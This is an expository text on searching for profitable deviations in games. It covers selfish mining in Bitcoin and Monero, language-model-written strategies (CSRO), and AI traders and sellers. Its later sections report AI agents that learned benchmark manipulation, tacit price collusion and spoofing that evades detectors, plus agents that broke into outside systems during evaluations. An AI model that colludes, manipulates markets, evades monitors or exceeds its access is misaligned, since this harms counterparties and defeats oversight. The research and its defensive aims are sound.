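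The rules of each game were the same for both methods, so the difference in welfare came from how the methods explored. An analyst who used the new method for rule A and standard PSRO for rule B could find higher welfare under rule A even if the two rules were identical. In the three-strategy example, adding strategy 2 first leads to a total of 98, and adding strategy 3 first leads to 80.

Using the same exploration method for both rules helps, but the method may suit one rule better than the other, just as a shared list of strategies may. It is better to run several methods under both rules and pool the equilibria before calculating $D^{\min}$ and $D^{\max}$. To test a claim that a rule prevents bad outcomes, the analyst should also search for low-welfare equilibria. Nguyen and colleagues show that an analyst can find better equilibria by looking for them, but real participants may have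 no reason to coordinate on those equilibria.

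## Three rounds of new strategies in Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin researchers originally concluded that nobody with less than half of the computing power could gain by breaking the rules. That conclusion changed as researchers added strategies to the game. Between 2013 and 2019, they added one new strategy, then calculated the best strategy for a lone attacker, and then trained several attackers against one another.

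### The rules and the early belief

Bitcoin records payments in batches called blocks, each linked to the one before. *Miners* compete to add the next block by using computers to search for the answer to a puzzle. A miner's chance of finding it first equals its share of the total computing power, and the winner earns new bitcoins and transaction fees. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that the chain gains a block every ten minutes on average.

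Miners who follow the rules publish each block at once and build on the longest chain they know of. If two chains are equally long, they build on the one they heard of first. Blocks that end up outside the longest chain earn nothing.

If everyone follows these rules, a miner with 10 per cent of the power earns 10 per cent of the rewards. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes the conventional belief that no minority could earn more than its share. Kroll and colleagues had proved that always extending the latest block was an equilibrium. But *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) points out that their model did not let miners hold a block back.

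### Selfish mining

In Eyal and Sirer's new strategy, *selfish mining*, the attacker keeps new blocks secret and builds on them, while honest miners waste effort on a public chain that the attacker may later overtake. The attacker can be one miner or a *pool*, a group that combines its power and shares the rewards. The attacker's next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret chain is ahead.

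| State | Attacker finds the next block | Others find the next block |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | Keeps it secret, for a lead of 1 | Accepts their block and starts again |
| Lead of 1 | Keeps it secret, for a lead of 2 | Publishes its own block, which creates a tie |
| Tie | Publishes it and earns two rewards | Earns one reward if they built on its block, or none if they built on their own |
| Lead of 2 | Keeps it secret, for a lead of 3 | Publishes everything and earns two rewards |
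| Lead of 3 or more | Keeps it secret, and the lead grows by 1 | Publishes one block, which will earn a reward, and the lead falls by 1 |

The attacker risks losing a block only when its lead is 1. The outcome of a tie depends partly on $g$, the share of honest power that builds on the attacker's block. If the attacker has a share $\alpha$ of all computing power, its share of the rewards is

$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\left[4\alpha + g(1-2\alpha)\right] - \alpha^3}{1 - \alpha\left[1 + (2-\alpha)\alpha\right]}$$

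With 40 per cent of the power and $g = 0$, this gives

$$R = \frac{0.4 \times 0.36 \times 1.6 - 0.064}{1 - 0.4 \times 1.64} = \frac{0.1664}{0.344} \approx 0.484$$

Out of every 1,000 blocks that miners find, the attacker finds 400 and loses 59 of them, while the others find 600 and lose 236. The attacker therefore has 341 of the 705 blocks that count and earns 48.4 per cent of the rewards, 21 per cent more than by honest mining. At first its income falls, because only 341 of its 400 blocks count. Its income rises once the software makes the puzzle easier to make up for the lost blocks.

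Selfish mining pays more than honest mining when $\alpha$ is above

$$\frac{1-g}{3-2g}$$

This threshold is one third at $g = 0$ and one quarter at $g = 0.5$. At $g = 1$ it is zero, because the attacker wins every tie. Eyal and Sirer argued that an attacker could bring $g$ close to 1 by adding many non-mining computers to the network to pass on the attacker's blocks quickly. They proposed that miners choose at random between equally long chains, which fixes $g$ at 0.5.

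Users of a Bitcoin forum had also suggested that large miners might withhold blocks, and *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) credits Lear Bahack with independently inventing a version of the strategy.

### The best strategy for a lone attacker

Selfish mining is a profitable deviation, but not a best response to honest mining. Sapirshtein and colleagues calculated one by treating the attacker's problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the best action depends only on the current state. The state consists of the lengths of the attacker's and the others' chains since they split, and whether a tie is possible or under way. After each new block, the attacker has up to four options:

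- *Adopt* the public chain and abandon its own.
- *Override* the public chain by publishing a longer one.
- *Match* the public chain by publishing one of equal length.
- *Wait* and keep mining in secret.

Sapirshtein and colleagues argue that other actions, such as building on a chain the attacker has already abandoned, cannot improve on these four. Limiting the attacker to the four therefore does not lower its best possible payoff, as long as everyone else mines honestly.

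Standard methods for solving such a model maximise a total, but the attacker wants the largest share. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guessed a share $\rho$, then added $1-\rho$ to the total for each of the attacker's blocks in the final chain and subtracted $\rho$ for each of the others'. If the best strategy has a positive total, the attacker can earn a share above $\rho$. In the example, selfish mining has a positive total at $\rho = 0.4$, since $341 \times 0.6$ is more than $364 \times 0.4$. The algorithm narrows down the guess until the best strategy's total is zero.

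The chains could grow without limit, so the program cut them off, at 75 blocks in most runs. One version forced the attacker to give up at the cut-off, which gave a lower bound on the attacker's maximum revenue. Another overpaid the attacker there, which gave an upper bound. The bounds were very close unless the attacker had nearly half of the mining power, so the result doesn't depend on whether a search found the best strategy.

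The improvement over selfish mining was small. With one third of the power and $g = 0$, selfish mining earns the same third of the revenue as honest mining, while the best strategy earns 33.7 per cent. The extra revenue comes partly from trying to catch up. If an attacker with 35 per cent of the power has one block and the others have two, a selfish miner abandons its block and the others earn two rewards.

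If the attacker instead continues until the others find another block, it overtakes them 12.25 per cent of the time and earns three rewards. Otherwise, the others earn three. Continuing adds one block to the chain on average, and the attacker earns 36.75 per cent of that block. Selfish mining earns 36.65 per cent overall, so continuing is very slightly better.

| Strategies considered | Smallest profitable share, $g = 0$ | Smallest profitable share, random choice in ties |
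|---|---|---|
| Honest mining only | 50% | 50% |
| Selfish mining added | 33.3% | 25% |
| Best strategy for a lone attacker | Slightly below 33.3% | 23.2% |

Random tie-breaking, Eyal and Sirer's remedy, helps an attacker that catches up from behind, because the attacker can force a tie even without a block ready in advance. The remedy is therefore a little weaker than they thought.

Changing the base game to include network delay had a much larger effect. Real blocks take seconds to spread, so honest miners sometimes split the chain by accident. Sapirshtein and colleagues sketch a proof that any miner, however small, can then gain by occasionally refusing to abandon a branch that has fallen behind. When a miner is one block behind in a long split, abandoning its branch would lose so many blocks that it does better by trying to catch up, even if the chance of success is small.

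The proof shows that honest mining is not an exact equilibrium, but not how much a small miner gains by deviating. Since long accidental splits are rare, the gain is probably negligible.

### Learned strategies and several attackers

The decision model works because honest miners never change their behaviour. With two attackers, each has to guess what the other is hiding, and both may adapt. In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, a form of the black-box search described earlier, for such cases. They first tested it with one attacker, where the answer was known. At $g = 0.5$, the program learned to mine honestly when it had less than 25 per cent of the mining power, and came within 1 per cent of the best revenue when it had more.

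Hou and colleagues then let an attacker with the learned strategy compete against one using the 2015 strategy. The learned strategy earned more than a second copy of the 2015 strategy did, so two attackers using the 2015 strategy are not in equilibrium. They note that they might have reached the opposite conclusion if they had allowed only honest mining and the 2015 strategy. In their view, earlier work made this kind of mistake when it found an equilibrium in "semi-selfish" mining among a simplified set of strategies.

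Hou and colleagues' own first simulator also left out an important strategy. Following earlier models, it let attackers act only after seeing the honest miners' move. This was meant to favour the attackers, but it prevented them from copying honest mining exactly, and they sometimes earned less than honest miners did. The researchers corrected the timing before drawing their conclusions.

When three attackers learned at the same time, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly, even though the training initially rewarded them for withholding blocks. In the run that Hou and colleagues show in detail, each attacker had 17.33 per cent of the mining power. A single attacker of that size would not profit from selfish mining either, unless it won most ties, so this run is weak evidence about larger attackers. Hou and colleagues say their results suggest, but do not prove, that honest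 mining is an equilibrium among three or more strategic miners.

The program also found a new attack on a simplified version of Casper FFG, a voting system then planned for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Voters choose between competing blocks called checkpoints, and those who back the losing one pay a penalty. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker mines two checkpoints in secret.
2. When honest miners publish a rival checkpoint, it releases its first one.
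3. It waits until the rival has almost a third of the votes.
4. It releases the second checkpoint, which makes its chain longer. The rules now direct the remaining voters to its side, and the early honest voters pay the penalty.

The attack raised the attacker's voting rewards by up to 30 per cent. An earlier proof had shown that honest voting was an equilibrium when voting was analysed separately from mining. As with false names in auctions, the profitable deviation used an action that the proof's model left out.

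Later work has extended the method to other payoffs and rules. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025) covers WeRLman, a deep-learning method for mining with occasional very large transaction fees, and "selfish proposing", a similar attack on systems that choose block producers by how much of the currency they hold instead of their computing power. Large fees matter because they give miners an extra reason to compete for particular blocks. In August 2024, Bitcoin fees per block rose from 0.14 to 9.52 bitcoins within two blocks, while the fixed reward was 3.125.

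### Evidence from Bitcoin

The largest Bitcoin pool is big enough for selfish mining to be a realistic option. Világgazdaság's *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article, reports that Foundry, the largest pool, has about 30 per cent of the computing power and AntPool, the next largest, has 18 to 19 per cent. In Eyal and Sirer's model, a pool with 30 per cent of the power profits from selfish mining if $g$ is above 0.25. It would earn 32.7 per cent of the rewards at $g = 0.5$, but only 27.3 per cent at $g = 0$.

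*Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) records that Foundry mined seven blocks in a row in March 2026 and displaced two blocks by other pools. This led to suspicions of selfish mining, but a pool with 30 per cent of the mining power should mine at least seven blocks in a row about once every 45 days by chance. U.Today's *Bitcoin Researcher Explains Why Block Reorg Was Not Malicious Attack* adds that Foundry briefly worked on the rival blocks before returning to its own chain, which a miner with a secret chain would have no reason to do.

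Fast pairs of blocks from the same pool are also weak evidence. *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts* (2026), a forum post, reports hundreds of pairs less than 30 seconds apart. About 5 per cent of all gaps should be that short, so a pool with 30 per cent of the hashing power that found 67,531 blocks, as Foundry did, would produce roughly 1,000 such pairs by chance. Even an honest pool gets a head start after finding a block, because it can begin on the next one while other pools are still receiving the last.

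*Twisted by the Pools* (2022) applied a statistical test to five currencies, including Bitcoin, and its results agree with a report from Monacoin, a smaller currency, of selfish mining on its network. The test identifies miners with unusually many consecutive blocks, which can have causes other than selfish mining. According to *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023), researchers had never applied most of the other proposed tests to real currencies, so those tests provide no evidence for or against selfish mining.

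The number of discarded blocks is more informative. If a pool with 30 per cent of the power practised ordinary selfish mining all the time at $g = 0.5$, miners would lose about 21 per cent of the blocks they found. Accidental splits occur about once every 60 blocks, according to Eyal and Sirer. The attacker could hide its identity but not such a large rise in discarded blocks.

*Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) cites a proof that a miner with 38.2 per cent of the mining power can profit from a form of selfish mining that leaves no statistical trace in the pattern of splits. Foundry has less power than that. The evidence therefore makes continuous selfish mining by a large Bitcoin pool unlikely, but it cannot rule out short or disguised attempts.

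### Costs outside the models

Eyal and Sirer expected a selfish pool above the threshold to keep attracting miners until it controlled the currency. They noted that some pools already exceeded 25 per cent of mining power in 2013 and, at times, one third. The takeover has not happened, although Foundry is again above 25 per cent.

One deterrent is the initial loss of income. Bitcoin changes the puzzle's difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks. A pool with 30 per cent of the power and $g = 0.5$ would earn about 14 per cent less than usual for the first 18 days. Even if nothing else changed, it would need another four weeks to make up the loss. Hou and colleagues are right that the loss matters little over a long enough period, but a pool's members might leave before then. If the pool shrank to 25 per cent of the power, the gain would disappear.

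The price of bitcoin could fall too. A drop of about 8 per cent would cancel this pool's long-run gain and also reduce the value of any bitcoins and mining equipment it owned. Hou and colleagues left out bitcoin's price and the cost of electricity because these are hard to model.

Some omitted strategies favour the attacker. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that a selfish miner can also attempt *double spending*, which means paying for something publicly while hiding a conflicting payment in its secret chain. If the secret chain wins after the seller has delivered, the attacker keeps both the goods and the money. A miner whose selfish mining breaks even can therefore attempt this at no cost.

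Regret calculated from block rewards alone can thus be too high or too low, even if the list of strategies is complete. Honest mining may persist because $g$ is low, because the coin's price matters more than a small gain in rewards, or because other attackers would respond. The absence of visible attacks doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

### A campaign that did not pay

In 2025, another blockchain network, Qubic, openly ran a selfish mining campaign against the currency Monero and described it as a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, traced 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed to Qubic, or 23.4 per cent. Qubic's hourly share sometimes approached or briefly exceeded half, but its daily share never reached 51 per cent.

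Overall, Qubic earned no more than it would have by honest mining, both because its average share of 23.4 per cent was below the selfish-mining threshold at $g = 0.5$ and because it executed the strategy poorly. It varied its rules for releasing blocks without settling on the best ones, and at eleven points in the chain it wasted work by mining two competing blocks of its own. Monero's users monitored the campaign and published some of the hidden blocks after reconstructing them, and Qubic responded by making its activity harder to observe.

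Qubic may have had reasons that a model of mining rewards leaves out. It reported selling the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners, and the campaign brought it publicity. Lee and Kim also mention the *Goldfinger attack*, in which the attacker benefits from weakening the target currency, so a fall in the currency's price rewards the attacker instead of deterring it.

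Observed behaviour therefore differs from the models in two ways. Large Bitcoin pools do not appear to use a strategy that could raise their block rewards, and Qubic used one that did not raise its own. To predict which deviations participants will use, an analyst needs to know what they stand to gain or lose besides block rewards, which adding more mining strategies to the model cannot show.

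## AI participants that search for their own strategies

Bitcoin researchers took about six years to go from identifying selfish mining to training attackers against one another. An AI participant could run that kind of search for strategies on its own and repeat it whenever its rivals change.

If the analyst searches harder than any participant, the regret figure, which is the largest gain the analyst finds, is a reasonable guide to the gains that participants will notice. If a participant searches harder than the analyst, the figure is too low. In the auctions for five goods, the hand-written rule found no gain but trained strategies gained a lot, so the rule's result is no guide to what bidders who can train networks will find.

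A report should therefore describe the search behind each regret figure, for example "no gain above 0.01 in 20 runs of this language model, with ten revisions per run and the opponents' code in the prompt." Without these details, it is hard to know which participants the figure covers. The figure in this example doesn't cover a participant with a newer model or a larger budget.

### Strategies written as code

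PSRO normally trains a neural network for each new strategy. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write each one as a computer program instead. Their method, CSRO, works as follows:

1. Play the programs on the list against each other and find an equilibrium among them.
2. Give the language model the rules of the game, the format that a program must follow, and either the code of the equilibrium programs or a description of how they play.
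3. Ask for a program that beats the equilibrium mixture, and measure its average payoff against that mixture.
4. In some versions, have the model revise the program in the light of its score.
5. Add the program to the list and return to step 1.

Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simplest version keeps the first program the model writes. *Linear refinement* asks the model for up to ten rewrites if the program is losing. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model changes many programs in parallel and then makes further changes to those that score well.

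One of the test games was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who throws at random breaks even on average, even against predictable opponents. The researchers tested each method's final equilibrium against 43 hand-written programs from competitions that Darse Billings described in 2000. Most of the programs look for patterns in the opponent's throws. The table gives the average result over all 43 and the average loss to the most damaging one.

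| Method | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| CSRO, linear refinement with the code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO, first attempt with opponents described | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| CSRO, first attempt with no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 |
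| Q-learning (from an earlier study) | −0.5 | 8.6 |

In this game, a worst loss is also a measured regret, because it equals what a player would gain by switching to the most damaging program. Standard PSRO finished with an equilibrium that had no regret against the strategies on its own list, yet a hand-written program from about 2000 could win 423 points against it in 1,000 throws. Changing only how the loop generated new strategies reduced this loss to 25.2 points.

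The 25.2 averages only three runs, with a reported uncertainty of 20.3, while the other CSRO figures average five. It is also the lowest result among the 14 CSRO variants that Hennes and colleagues compared on the same 43 programs, so it may be low partly by luck. The true value may be no lower than the 37.7 for linear refinement, but neither the small number of runs nor the choice of the lowest result comes close to explaining the gap to 423.2.

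### Why 43 opponents give only a lower bound

Exploitability is the loss to the best possible opponent, but the test includes only 43 opponents, so a program's exploitability could be much larger than the loss the test measures. The program with the highest average result in any run is an example. It combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw, weighting each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. Apart from random tie-breaking, its choice depends only on the record of past throws. An opponent with a copy of its code could therefore predict many of its throws, but none of the 43 programs has one.

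Sampling error has the opposite effect, making a player's worst loss look larger than it is. In the tests of the Gemma players, each opponent played 16 matches. Over that many matches, even a player who throws at random would appear to lose about 14 points to its worst opponent, so a small worst loss could be due to chance.

Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen strategies for this well-known game in its training data, but reply that it still had to respond to a particular mixture of new programs. The version with no information on its opponents supports both points. It beat the 43 programs on average, so the model evidently knew something useful about the game, but it lost 614 points to one of them. For an analyst, such prior knowledge makes the 43 programs a less independent test, but the search is just as relevant because participants can use the same model.

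The second game was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: a near-exact equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and a player that always folds when it can. CSRO with AlphaEvolve lost 4.4 to the equilibrium strategy, and standard PSRO lost 58.4. This is a weak test of exploitability, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to punish mistakes. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every throw to someone who always chooses paper.

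### Other systems that write strategies

CSRO builds on LLM-PSRO, which Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues presented in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025). They used a much smaller model, CodeLlama-7b, to write programs that play checkers. In each round, the model received the full code of the equilibrium mixture and wrote several candidates. The candidate with the highest win rate over 1,000 games joined the list.

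Each of the 20 runs started with three programs and added five. By the end, the original three had only about a quarter of the equilibrium probability, despite being three of the eight programs, so the new programs were probably stronger. But the programs in each run played only others from the same run, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good checkers player would win against them.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to study records of lost games and suggest improvements. A program joins the permanent pool only after winning at least 60 per cent of its games against opponents from it. This rule is sensible for building strong all-round players but poor for finding deviations, because it would probably reject the ring attacker that defeated KataGo but lost to amateurs.

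### Learning to manipulate a benchmark

Trained participants can also discover conduct that a market's designers would want to prevent. A *financial benchmark* is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, that determines payments under some contracts. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) simulated a market in which one trader, the manipulator, also held contracts tied to the benchmark. Every trader, including the manipulator, used random zero-intelligence strategies.

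*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate the benchmark. Its trading profit fell, but its contracts gained more than enough to offset the drop.

Total surplus among the traders rose, but this doesn't show that manipulation is beneficial overall, because the total excludes whoever holds the other side of the manipulator's contracts. Suppose the manipulator moves the benchmark by one point and its contracts pay 100 per point. The manipulator gains 100 on the contracts and loses 20 on its trades, and the other traders lose 10, so the traders as a group gain 70. The holder of the other side of the contracts loses 100, so everyone together is worse off by 30.

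A simulator that left out the contracts would record this deviation as a loss of 20, so no search in that simulator, however powerful, would find it profitable. The study is also limited because the other traders kept their zero-intelligence strategies and never learned to protect themselves.

In a 2023 talk, *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Álvaro Cartea presented conditions under which a trading algorithm will learn to spoof, and reported that market data from Nasdaq met them. His model is deliberately simple, with prices that can move by only one step, so the result is a warning that algorithms could learn to spoof in real markets but isn't evidence that they already do.

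### Gains that depend on the simulator

A strong search is also good at finding mistakes in the simulator. If a program rounds every payment down to a whole cent, a strategy that buys in pieces worth half a cent gets everything free. This raises the strategy's payoff in the base game but would not work in the actual market.

Most such errors are harder to spot because they come from reasonable assumptions. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) concerns one trained trader among simulated retail traders who follow the crowd. According to its title, cycles of manipulation required a square-root rule for price impact, in which a trade four times as large moves the price twice as far. An analyst who assumed the wrong rule for a market could therefore miss manipulation or predict manipulation that never happens.

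The analyst can repeat the search under several plausible assumptions and keep the deviations that remain profitable under all of them. Strategies written as code are easier to check because a person can read them and see what they exploit. For example, a reader can see that a program splits every purchase into half-cent pieces, but couldn't see this from the weights of a neural network.

### Language models as bidders

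Many AI participants will be less capable than these searches suggest. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Game of Thoughts* that simply letting language models choose actions can produce poor strategies that are easy to exploit.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven auction settings. They told each model to maximise its expected profit and compared its bids with theory and with published experiments on people. In second-price auctions, where bidding one's full value is always best, people tend to bid too much. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much, as people do.

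Underbidding of this kind may persist because it costs the bidder little. If both bidders in the two-bidder second-price auction bid 0.9 of their values, the seller receives 10 per cent less than with truthful bids, but a bidder who switched to bidding the full value would gain only about 0.9 per cent. A regret figure near zero would leave out most of the effect, as in the first-price auction.

GPT-5-mini, the only model in the study that reasons at length before each decision, bid almost exactly at equilibrium in the private-value settings where it gave usable bids. Evidence that language models bid badly may therefore go out of date quickly. Weak bidders also don't protect the rest of the analysis, because rivals can exploit their mistakes.

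Shah and colleagues instead tested whether language models could stand in for people when a designer compares auction formats. The three large models without extended reasoning found first-price auctions harder than second-price ones, as people do. GPT-5-mini made too few errors to show this pattern. A model that predicts the behaviour of AI bidders well may be a poor substitute for human bidders, so an analyst should decide which kind of participant to simulate.

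### Language models as sellers

In *Bertrand competition*, sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller has a reason to undercut the others, which drives prices down towards cost.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first ran this game with seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings. After ten million periods, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. Language models behaved differently depending on how the researchers had set them up:

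- Agents that saw the full record of recent prices, including the rival's, and posted a new price every period kept prices high when they played each other.
- Agents that received a summary of past results and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices.
- In some mixed pairs, one agent held its price at the maximum while the other sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price for a short time to win some sales.

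According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as sellers quickly reached high prices without communicating or being told to coordinate. The models' written plans mentioned a fear of price wars. Seemingly harmless changes in prompt wording affected how high the prices went.

### Joint deviations

Regret can be low even when prices are high, because it measures only what one player could gain by switching alone. Suppose two sellers have no costs and a customer will pay up to 10. Each seller chooses a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and they share it if they tie. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average.

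If both sellers always charge 1, each earns 0.5 per round, or 5 over ten rounds. A seller who raises the price alone sells nothing, so the profile has zero regret. Another strategy is to charge 10 until someone charges less, then charge 1 forever. A seller who adopts it alone gives up the first round's sales and earns 4.5, but if both adopt it, each earns 50.

Neither seller can then gain by undercutting. A seller who charges 9 in the first round earns 9 at once and an average of 4.5 afterwards, or 13.5 in total. High prices are therefore also an equilibrium, but double oracle would never find it starting from low prices, because no single switch is profitable there and the method stops in its first round.

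An analyst can extend regret to a group of players $C$ who switch together:

$$\epsilon_C(\sigma) = \max_{t_C}\, \min_{i \in C}\left[u_i(t_C, \sigma_{-C}) - u_i(\sigma)\right]$$

Here $t_C$ gives a new strategy to every member of the group, and $\sigma_{-C}$ denotes the strategies of everyone else. For each joint switch, the formula takes the smallest gain of any member, and its value is the largest of these over all joint switches. For a group of one, this value is ordinary regret. In the pricing example, it is 0 for each seller alone and 45 for the pair.

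The analyst should then check whether each member would keep to the new strategy. If both sellers agree to charge 10 with no threat of punishment, either can gain by undercutting, and the agreement may collapse. Checking every group soon becomes impractical, since ten players can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The analyst can reasonably start with participants who meet often or use the same software, since one update from its supplier can change all its users' strategies together.

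The same reasoning makes it unsafe to ignore the second-price auction equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. In a single auction, the second bidder gets nothing in return for giving up, but if the auction repeats, the two can take turns winning. Each then earns 0.25 per auction on average, instead of the 0.167 from truthful bidding, and the seller receives nothing.

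### Actions the simulator lacks

CSRO's programs played only sequences of ordinary throws in rock-paper-scissors, and the benchmark manipulator used ordinary trades. These new strategies were built from actions already in the simulator, so a better search could find them. A search cannot find a strategy that needs an action the simulator doesn't have.

Communication is one such action, and opening a second account to bid under a false name, discussed earlier, is another. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages, so a simulator without a message channel would have understated the collusion.

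AI participants may also be able to read one another's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who instead submits a program that defects earns 1 rather than 5, because the other program defects too. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, although an analyst who modelled only the two moves would calculate its regret as 2.

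In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the other player's program and revises its own in response. This method worked in several small coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game. The researchers didn't test whether participants with opposing interests would use access to each other's programs to exploit each other.

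Missing actions can lie outside the game. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. To account for such actions, an analyst has to examine what the participants can reach, such as accounts, messages, files and networks, and either block each one or add it to the base game.

### Searching before launch and again afterwards

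An organiser can use AI to search for strategies under new rules before the rules take effect. Participants will have access to much the same models, so this search covers more of what they might find than a hand-written list does. Planted deviations, described earlier, give a rough estimate of how much the search misses. The organiser should use several models, and should also reward groups of agents for their joint profit so that the test includes collusion.

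The test has to cover the whole system that participants will use. Bichler and colleagues conclude that examining the prompt and the underlying model is not enough, because what an agent sees and how often it acts also affect prices. Testing whole systems requires many tests, since five models, four prompts and three kinds of memory make 60 possible agents and 1,830 pairings, including each agent against itself.

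A result obtained before launch will also become outdated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the CSRO figures, is from 2025, and participants can now use stronger ones. The organiser should repeat the search when a much better model appears and run the old search alongside the new one. If only the new search finds a gain, the first test missed a strategy that was already available. If both find one, the market has probably changed.

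### Monitoring and safer rules

Monitoring can reveal deviations that were not found in testing. A participant who earns far more than the predicted equilibrium payoff may have found such a deviation, though lower costs or luck could also explain the difference. In the double-auction experiment, regulatory oversight reduced collusion among the language-model sellers, while pressure to make more profit made collusion start sooner and reach higher levels.

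Participants can adapt to monitoring too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a 2020 experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer learned to evade steadily improving detectors. Its disguised orders were less effective at moving the price, so detection limited the harm even when it failed to identify the spoofer. The paper notes that a more sophisticated manipulator might evade detection without losing effectiveness.

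When the rules make a simple strategy the best reply to whatever others do, the analysis depends less on which strategies it includes. In a second-price auction, for example, a better AI cannot find a bid that beats the truthful one, as long as bidders act alone.

Even first-price auctions have a guarantee that better search does not weaken. The earlier bound of half the highest possible value requires only that each bidder earns at least as much as they would by bidding half their value. A bidder that searches well will easily meet that condition in a single auction. The bound can fail in repeated auctions, because a bidder may pass up a profitable bid now to avoid retaliation later.

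An organiser can also change the rules to make a troublesome strategy less attractive, without knowing every form it might take. In Shah and colleagues' simulated online marketplace, 63 per cent of language-model bidders' decisive bids came in the last scheduled period when the auction closed at a fixed time, compared with 7 per cent when late bids extended the auction.
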